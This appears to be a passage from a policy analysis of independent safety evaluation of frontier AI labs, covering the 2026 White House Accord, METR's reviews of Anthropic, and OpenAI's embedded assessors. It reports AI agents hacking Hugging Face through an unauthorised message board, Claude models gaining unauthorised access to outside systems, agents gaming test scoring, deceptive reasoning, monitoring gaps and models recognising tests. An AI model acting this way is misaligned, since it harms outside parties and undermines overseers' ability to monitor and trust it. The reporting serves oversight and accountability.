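Two of the paper's authors, Markus Anderljung and Stephen Casper, also signed the letter, so the two documents are not entirely independent of each other. Together they give seven conditions for judging an agreement:

1. No developer owns the evaluator, buys other significant services from it or makes its pay depend on the result.
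2. The evaluator sees what the company's own senior risk assessors see.
3. The work covers the company's internal use of its models, including monitoring and permissions.
4. The assessment is continuous, with a public report at least every quarter.
5. The evaluator decides what to publish, and the company can request only narrow redactions for a limited time.
6. The evaluator can take an urgent problem straight to the board.
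7. The company cannot punish the evaluator for an unwelcome finding.

### The Accord of 29 September

On 29 September, Trump had lunch at the White House with the heads of the largest AI companies, and they agreed on a one-page text. It is titled the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and "Super Intelligence" is the term Trump wants the government to use for AI. Duball calls the text the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

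Under the Accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes them most fully.

The first layer consists of internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. These controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed cases in which their models did so during tests.

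In the second layer, an internal team checks that the controls operate as intended and that the company fixes any problems. In the third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work. In the fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the teams running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

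Six people signed for the companies: Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos were at the lunch, but their companies did not sign, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) also lists neither company as a signatory.

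| Company | Head called for embedded evaluators | Signed the Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes (Hassabis) | Yes (Pichai) |
| xAI | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | No |
| Meta | Not among the five | Yes |
| Nvidia | Not among the five | Yes |
| Amazon | Not among the five | No |

Microsoft's absence from the accord is odd because, about two weeks earlier, its chief executive had called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, which goes further than the accord does.

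The Accord's origins may explain why it requires less. Stan relays reports by Semafor and Politico that Zuckerberg was its main architect. He had discussed the idea with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at a state dinner for China's president, and circulated a draft before the lunch. Huang helped gather support. Rugaber and colleagues write that both men had played down fears of runaway AI and stressed each company's responsibility for its own products. The Accord follows the same approach, since each company sets up every layer itself. Its four commitments do not include the employee-like access that evaluators had asked for eleven days earlier.

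The Accord still adds to earlier pledges on outside testing. Most of those concerned models nearing release, while the Accord's auditor would examine controls that also operate during training. Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, which includes a rule on outside evaluators, but has now promised an outside check of its own design. The change is smaller for the other signatories. NPR notes that companies were already doing some of these things or had committed to them.

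Of the seven conditions, the Accord does best on auditors' ability to report to the board, since the independent committee is supposed to receive their reports. It also covers at least part of the company's internal use of its models. It requires the auditor to be independent but does not define "independent". The four commitments do not specify what the auditor can access, how often it reports, what it may publish or how it is protected if the company dislikes the result.

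### The deadlines of 3 December

The Accord originally had no dates or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would have about ten people "watch over the whole enterprise". On 4 October he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*).

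The task force met the six companies on 3 December, and the White House published a set of deadlines that evening. The table is based on the list in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The last column shows what the deadlines leave undecided.

| Deadline | Commitment | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size and powers |
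| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | What the auditor examines, and by when |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | When the full controls will be working |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | What counts as the minimum |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have the board's independent committee check that the company is keeping to the Accord | Whether the auditor will have reported by then |

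The last commitment is worded more weakly than the rest. The companies "will aim to" have the committee meet, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A company whose committee first met after January could therefore still say it had kept the commitment.

Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The list also sets no date for a first audit report, for publishing one, or for fixing the problems an auditor finds. A company could sign a contract on 31 December, receive its first report a year later, and still keep every dated promise.

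The order of the deadlines creates another problem. Companies must hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for their controls. This could work well if the auditors help identify what the standards should include, although an auditor that writes the standards would then be checking its own work. The January board meetings could easily take place before any auditor has assessed anything, and directors would then be reviewing compliance based on what their own staff told them.

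As of 6 December, none of the deadlines had passed. A company with no auditor in January would count as "delayed", however good the eventual audit. If an auditor were in place on time but contracted to check only a few harmless controls, the audit would do little to verify the company's safety claims.

### Who counts as an auditor

Avani Desai, chief executive of the cybersecurity assessment firm Schellman, made the most detailed criticism. In a Fortune essay, *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) argues that the Accord fails to define who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. In one of Desai's examples, a firm helps to design a developer's safety controls, agrees to a narrow scope and then gives those controls a favourable report, which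 customers might read as approval of the whole system.

Schellman sells accredited AI assessments of the kind Desai recommends, as Fortune discloses beside the essay. Strict accreditation rules would probably bring the firm business and keep some competitors out. But Desai also writes that assurance firms and technical evaluators have different strengths and that neither is automatically qualified to assess everything, which someone purely promoting an audit firm would be unlikely to volunteer.

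The criticism is right on the main point. Financial auditors follow accounting standards and professional rules developed over decades, and no comparable rules exist for auditing a frontier developer. Who should do the auditing is also unsettled. Curi mentions the defence contractor Booz Allen, which already evaluates AI systems for clients, and a former Trump adviser's suggestion that the programmer John Carmack step in. Musk's idea of review by rival developers would fail the AI Evaluator Forum's first condition, because a frontier company would control the evaluator.

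The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, and the insurance start-up AIUC have begun to combine the two kinds of expertise. According to Desai, their joint service pairs a standard examination of a company's security controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. A co-founder of AIUC also signed the evaluators' letter.

Defining the auditor would not be enough, because much also depends on what "working" means. Suppose a developer's rule requires software to monitor every AI agent in its main computing system. An auditor checks a sample of agents, finds that all were monitored, and reports that the control works. But the company also runs hacking tests in a separate system that the rule does not mention. The report would be accurate even though the most dangerous activity was unmonitored. A technical evaluator would be more likely than an auditor to ask why the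 rule left out the tests. Under the Accord, companies can use either kind of examiner and will write the minimum standards themselves.

The Accord allows for an "auditor or evaluator", but the December commitment is to "hire" an auditor, which is also difficult to apply to METR because it says it takes no funding from frontier developers. A company that gives METR access without paying it might reasonably claim to have met the commitment, and the check would be more independent than a paid one. If the White House insists on a paid auditor, the companies will need to hire a second organisation.

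### A quick promise or a weak one

The Accord's main advantage over legislation is speed. The companies have about three months from signing to hire an auditor, whereas California's dropped audit clause would not have taken effect until 2030. According to Curi, there was general agreement in September that Washington was unlikely to act soon. For the next year or so, the realistic alternative to a voluntary audit was probably no federal audit requirement.

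Supporters mostly present the Accord in terms of responsibility and balance. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the Accord aims to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called it "a start".

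Narayanan's colleague Robin Jia doubted that anyone should put "so much faith in self-policing" and pointed to the recent hacking incidents, whose consequences will grow as models improve. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center went further, arguing that the only way to reduce the risks is through legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers. The Associated Press report carried by NPR quoted both.

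The history of voluntary deadlines supports the sceptics. xAI promised a final safety framework within three months, took about six and faced no penalty. But the new deadlines are public and precise, so journalists will know on 1 January which companies have named an auditor, and a government task force is following them. The FTC can also act against companies that deceive consumers, which might discourage a company from announcing an audit that never took place. None of this would do much to prevent an audit that is real but superficial.

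The Accord's text leaves room for later rules: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Trump said on the same day that he would never stifle the technology's growth.

### Evaluators and effective altruism

Some White House officials and AI executives think the established evaluators are too close to the companies they examine. Critics have also singled out some evaluators, including individuals at METR, for ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people think AI could cause human extinction.

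Curi gives two examples involving METR. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also left to work at METR. METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board only after the investigation ended, and METR says it takes no money from frontier developers. Companies and safety officials add that AI research has always been a small field, and that people who have worked at a developer are well suited to judging its models.

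METR's reply addresses the worry about money well, but it addresses personal ties less completely. An investigator can have friends or a spouse at a company, or hope to work there later, without taking its money. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter covers such ties only through its general demand that evaluators disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. That is probably the most anyone can ask for now, because a ban on hiring former employees of developers would exclude many of the people who know where to look.

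The two charges also imply opposite biases. Closeness to a developer should make an evaluator too lenient, while membership of a movement worried about extinction should make it too alarmist. An organisation could have both biases, but they would not reliably cancel out. Using several evaluators with different backgrounds, as the letter recommends, would help more than searching for one that nobody objects to. It would also let the White House add evaluators it trusts without excluding METR.

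### Amodei's proposal for mandatory evaluators

Amodei had called for mandatory safety testing in July, and he still supported it after signing a voluntary accord. He proposed a law for frontier developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. Under this law, the government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

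A law of this kind would make Anthropic's September pledge binding on its competitors, including those that had only called for evaluators or said nothing. It could also settle questions the Accord leaves to each company, such as how much an evaluator sees and when it must report.

Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* in December. The phrase describes rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, usually by burdening competitors. The objection is weak as a defence of small start-ups, because the proposal covers frontier developers. It applies better to competition among large companies, because Anthropic already has METR staff working with employee-like access. A law modelled on that arrangement would require little change at Anthropic, while a competitor without embedded evaluators would have to build the whole system. Lawmakers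 could reduce this advantage by setting the level of access and letting companies meet it in different ways, or by having a public body choose the evaluators.

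## Anthropic and its outside reviewers

METR began reviewing Anthropic's safety claims in October 2025, a year before Anthropic announced that METR staff would work inside the company. Anthropic chose METR for this work. METR takes no cash from Anthropic but accepts free use of its models. Over the year METR saw more of the company and grew more critical of its arguments, but redactions removed most of its best evidence from its most ambitious report.

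### METR's reviews up to mid-2026

Most of the reviews concern Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company makes its case for how dangerous its current models are, including when its own staff use them. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It put the risk of these models contributing substantially to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions at "very low, but not fully negligible". For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts and other internal material, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public. METR broadly agreed with Anthropic's risk assessment.

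In early 2026, Anthropic again shared an unredacted report, this time on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) discusses both the report's argument and the redactions made for the public version. It found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places.

The review of May 2026 was much harsher. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) replied that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's more serious criticism was that the argument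 did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could fully automate it.

METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It agreed because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including its own test results.

METR published two versions of this review. The first assessed the report as METR originally received it, and the second took account of changes Anthropic was planning. METR recommended reading the first. The updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, still found the support for the conclusion inadequate. Publishing both is good practice, because otherwise a developer could fix a weak argument after seeing the criticism and leave readers with only the milder review.

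METR had much less access when it tested new models before release. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks through the kind of interface customers use, with a small amount of extra information from Anthropic. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve. METR thought the model probably could not automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it was unable to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It wrote that a more confident assessment would need more time, more evaluations and more information from the developer.

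This was not a meaningful check on whether Mythos 5 could automate research. Anthropic was only partly responsible, because METR had too few tasks that were hard enough.

### The review of 20 October

Anthropic published its second full risk report in August 2026. It covers February to July and runs to 186 pages, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

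Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) defends that estimate with claims about capability, alignment and safeguards. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, and "very unlikely" to have unnoticed, severe misalignment that runs through all of their behaviour. It expects safeguards such as monitoring to prevent catastrophic harm from most kinds of misalignment. If a model did have the worst kind, severe and hidden misalignment throughout its behaviour, Anthropic thinks safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

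Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk from its July models was low. They believed this mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and put much less weight on Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk.

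This is a much weaker endorsement than "METR agrees that the risk is low" would suggest. Limited capability cannot keep the risk low as models improve, because Anthropic is working to remove the limits, whereas alignment and safeguards can in principle keep up. The review covers models that existed in July, and by the time METR published it, Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 5.5.

The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report. These led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR had already found one serious flaw in March, a setting that could exempt an agent's traffic from monitoring.

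Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions in response to its feedback. This is to Anthropic's credit, although a reviewer who knows that the company can veto a report may soften it without being asked. METR did at least tell readers about the veto.

The reviewers had much poorer access. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They could judge whether the company's evidence supported its conclusion, and found that it mostly did not, but they could not determine whether the risk was in fact low because they had to take Anthropic's account of its own tests and monitoring on trust. By the standard applied to other developers, the review was not a real check on the level of risk.

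### Six METR staff inside the company

On 15 October, five days before that review appeared, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access, as Amodei had pledged in September. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

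METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic gave up its veto over them but can still require narrow redactions.

Anthropic's main argument for the arrangement is that it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but cannot publish all the information behind them. Evaluators can see the confidential material and give the public their reasoned conclusions. The company says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does.

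This would fix the main weakness of the 20 October review. An evaluator with a company laptop can check whether the monitoring works as a report describes, question the engineers who built it, and look for incidents that the report left out. Such access also fits the AI Evaluator Forum's demand that evaluators see what a company's senior risk assessors see. It is less certain that the arrangement fits the Forum's demands on publication, because much depends on how much a "narrow" redaction can remove.

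### SecureBio, Accenture and Hugging Face

Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Both have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic was in early discussions with several other organisations in October, including Hugging Face.

The AI Evaluator Forum wants developers to use several evaluators and let them disagree publicly. Accenture's weaker publication rights make that harder. If Accenture and METR disagreed about a safeguard, METR would be freer to explain its conclusions publicly.

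Accenture's independence is a separate question. In December 2025 the firm announced a multi-year business partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to corporate customers. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough that it could meet this standard. But the Forum also rules out evaluators that have other significant commercial business with the developer, and Accenture probably fails that stricter rule. SecureBio and METR are more likely to meet it.

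Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that access is not enough and that an evaluator's expertise and repeatable tests also matter, according to EconoTimes. Under Anthropic's arrangement, repeatability is harder to achieve than expertise, because nobody outside can repeat the work when an evaluator bases a conclusion on confidential data.

### How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

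METR published its first major assessment since the announcement on 5 November. METR examined how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of that increase was due to AI. This matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors may have less and less time to test each one.

METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, so about nine of the eleven weeks came before the public announcement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team amounted to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed around fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR had far more access than for the misalignment review, but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it still lacked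 unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

The main measure was an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Anthropic adapted it from one that the research group Epoch AI maintains. METR compared the recent growth of Anthropic's scores with their growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
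| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index with other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The central estimate is that Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain this, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the causes simply add up, Anthropic would be improving its models at only about 1.2 times the earlier pace without AI's help. Lorica writes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

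Every estimate in the table is above 1, which is reasonably good evidence that the pace has increased. The size of the increase is much less certain. METR says the lower figure of 1.4 may be due to Anthropic's earlier scores being too low, or to its models being less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors. The estimates are also for well-specified tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work could be slower. The 80% figure is a judgement that METR calls substantially uncertain.

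Even so, the assessment showed that Anthropic's public account had been misleading. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

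The public wording was defensible as a best guess, but it removed the doubt, which was what an outsider most needed to know. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR's complaint in May that Anthropic had neglected acceleration short of full automation now looks well founded.

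### What Anthropic removed from the assessment

Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, and could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

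Anthropic's reason is serious. If a company has found a way to make AI research go twice as fast, publishing the details would help its competitors do the same. People worried about the pace of AI development have reason to want those details kept private. But the same reason could apply to almost any good evidence about research speed, so even a narrow right to redact could let a company remove most of that evidence. The right to redact this assessment was broader, covering any non-public information.

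Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had earlier taken part in a pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), which stated that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Anthropic also left the 20 October review intact, although it could have blocked it entirely. How much of a report the public sees may depend as much on its subject as on the contract.

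The redactions also make METR's judgement harder to assess. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about how to combine it. Another expert might conclude from the same data that the true figure was 1.3, but the public has no way to find out. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that safety standards cannot develop if people have to rely on opaque judgement, because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. An auditor who applies an agreed standard can keep the evidence confidential without much loss, but METR is still working out what the standard should be, and other researchers cannot help improve it if they cannot see the data.

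### Whether METR can act as a check

A week after Anthropic's announcement, Aswad (2026) asked whether the company's approach would create meaningful oversight, in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, published in the legal journal Just Security. There is reason to doubt that it would, because Anthropic picks its evaluators, decides which sensitive details they must leave out, and can end the arrangement if it no longer likes it.

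The last of these matters most. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that a bank cannot remove its supervisor. If Anthropic excludes METR, METR can tell the public, which would embarrass a company that has asked others to follow its example, but it cannot force Anthropic to readmit it. The mandatory system that Amodei proposed in November could remove this weakness, depending on who appoints the evaluators.

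Gyges, writing in September before Anthropic had published its terms, also made a detailed case against METR itself:

- **Personal ties.** METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.
- **Size.** METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.
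- **Free tokens.** Tokens are the units in which AI companies measure and sell the use of their models. METR refuses cash from developers but accepts tokens, which Gyges thinks are worth millions of dollars.
- **Donors.** METR received $10 million through a programme at RAND that Coefficient Giving had funded. Coefficient's main donors are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works there and is married to Anthropic's president.

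Two and a half people working for eleven weeks do about half a year of one person's work. That is enough to examine one question well, but not to monitor the whole company.

Gyges is less convincing on money. METR discloses that several companies have given it access and tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. It used the tokens for the November assessment mostly to analyse data. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so losing Anthropic's tokens would probably not threaten its survival. The indirect link through Coefficient Giving is real, but Gyges admits being unable to prove the suspicion that the RAND money was always meant for METR.

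METR depends on Anthropic more for access than for money. Donors cannot provide internal risk reports or interviews with engineers, and an evaluator might withhold criticism to keep that access.

So far METR has been fairly willing to criticize Anthropic. It has written that one Anthropic report did not support its own conclusion, that another was far from adequate, and that the company may have crossed its own warning threshold without saying so. METR nonetheless agreed with Anthropic about the overall level of risk in each of these reviews. It may well have been right, but the arrangement has not been tested in the case that matters most, where METR concludes that a model is too dangerous to use and Anthropic wants to use it.

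### Whether anyone checks Claude's values

Anthropic publishes a constitution describing the character and values it wants Claude to have, including honesty and support for human oversight. None of METR's reviews is meant to check whether Claude has them.

The reviews of automated research cover what Claude can do and how fast it is improving. The misalignment review is more relevant to Claude's values, but it assesses whether Claude is likely to cause a catastrophe. A model with bad values could pass that test because it is too weak to do much damage, and limited capability was the main reason METR agreed with Anthropic. The most relevant finding is that Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude has seriously wrong goals, which means the company cannot show that Claude has the right ones.

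The August risk report relies heavily on Anthropic's own assessment of its models' alignment and on its experience with earlier models. Anthropic acknowledges in the report that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, which would weaken this evidence.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. An evaluation partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. These cases are valuable because they show what a model does when its actions have real consequences, although a model that believed what it had been told would have thought it was in a test.

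Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents. The company discovered the transcripts of that incident in August, while gathering material to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Preparing for outside review was therefore useful before METR had read anything, but Anthropic still made the published judgement about Claude's alignment itself.

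A proper outside check of the constitution would be difficult. Companies rarely make safety claims precise enough to verify or disprove, Cotra writes, and it is hard to tell whether training has improved a model's values or taught it to do well on alignment benchmarks. An evaluator could not realistically audit the claim that Claude has good values, but could compare Claude's reports with the logs of its work to check whether it truthfully tells Anthropic's engineers which tests it has run.

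Amodei's September pledge included having embedded evaluators help assess the alignment of finished models and the training behind them. METR's six staff seem to have the access to try such a comparison, but its published reviews do not yet include one.

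## OpenAI and its embedded assessors

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI gave outside evaluators, which it calls assessors, more access to its internal records than they had generally been given before. METR worked from OpenAI's offices to investigate the July break-in at Hugging Face, and in November four organisations agreed to work inside the company. In between, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom say the company objected to how they had dealt with outside safety organisations.

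### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

In late July, OpenAI brought in METR to investigate how its agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together during the hacking test that led to the break-in. METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own account. METR's report was 91 pages long and OpenAI's was 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

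METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had used an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research did the work. The original plan was for them to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. After METR raised questions in its first report to the company about how OpenAI had assembled the data, OpenAI invited the team back for two days in early August. METR pointed out gaps in the data in its second report, and OpenAI responded by giving the team two more days and a larger dataset.

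At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search can easily miss agents that discussed the attack without carrying out any of it. On the third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any agent that had used the message board. METR already had some of these. The team also received more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

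METR was able to partly check OpenAI's claim that the data were nearly complete. It picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although many of the transcripts had small gaps. An evaluator with only a summary of the incident could not have made this check.

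### What METR could not examine

OpenAI let METR investigate only events from 26 June to 13 July, and the investigation covered seven specific questions. The agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July, so METR could not investigate that. Its remit also excluded earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming its claims was not part of METR's job.

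METR could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated this unreleased research model after the incident and said its own researchers could no longer use it either. METR could therefore read what the agents had done but could not rerun the test under different conditions. For example, many of the agents had a task that was unintentionally impossible, and METR could not test whether the model would have attacked anyone if the task had been possible.

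The investigators also had far more text than they could read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so of the agents in the incident. OpenAI provided roughly $400,000 worth of free use of its models for this, but METR took no payment. METR found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. METR spot-checked the work where it could, but could not rule out that Sol had lied.

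OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. It limited METR to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased others that it had quoted in a private report to the company. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from what the report notes.

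METR's investigators were unusually open about a different kind of pressure, their worry that the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. They acknowledge that this worry affected their drafting, editing and redactions. They stand by their conclusions, but readers cannot tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher.

Commenters on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, mostly blamed OpenAI for these limits. One asked why nobody outside the company was investigating how agents had gained administrator powers over OpenAI's own systems. Another wanted outside investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence given to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes. The comparison is a good one because air crash investigators can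 examine the airline's conduct as well as what happened to the aircraft.

METR's access was good enough to check most claims about what the agents did that week. It was not meaningfully delayed, since an incident can only be investigated after it happens. But OpenAI declined outside verification of its own response to the incident by leaving its investigation and planned fixes out of METR's remit.

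### From approving reports to requesting redactions

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) contains excerpts from its earlier contracts with outside testers. Testers needed OpenAI's written approval for any publication. The contracts treated both the outputs of unreleased models and their own terms as confidential, so a tester could not freely explain the conditions under which it had worked. OpenAI said its approval was a way to protect confidential information and ensure accuracy. It offered to pay all of its assessors, though some declined, and no payment depended on the results.

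OpenAI gave some of those testers more access than usual. For GPT-5, it provided early checkpoints, versions with fewer safeguards and, in several cases, the model's raw chain of thought. But the testers mostly examined what a model could do and how well its safeguards held.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company described broader aims on 22 September 2026. OpenAI wanted assessors to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that it is adequately managing the risks of a particular activity. Assessors would check whether the evidence supports the argument, whether staff followed its conditions, and whether training rewards deception. OpenAI would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

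This was a change from 2025, because an assessor of a safety case judges the company's reasoning and conduct as well as its model.

### The four agreements of November 2026

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-like access for outside evaluators. On 16 November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced OpenAI's agreements with Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

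The table compares the agreements. A dash means there is no confirmed information.

| | Apollo Research | Transluce | METR | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Four claims about models working against their developers | OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Models' internal workings, mainly during training |
| Length | Four months | Six weeks | — | — |
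| Staff | Six people | People whom OpenAI has approved | — | Interpretability researchers |
| Payment | — | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs | None, under METR's general policy | — |
| Access to employees | Pre-approved staff; others only after notice to OpenAI | Not in its published terms | — | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| Publication | Two reports, with possible redactions | One report, with possible redactions and no results on internal-only models | Independent, with possible redactions | Findings as the work progresses |

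**Apollo Research** has the most detailed assignment. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it will investigate whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control. OpenAI's description of the project, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), lists four claims for Apollo to test: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo had itself proposed nearly the same four claims.

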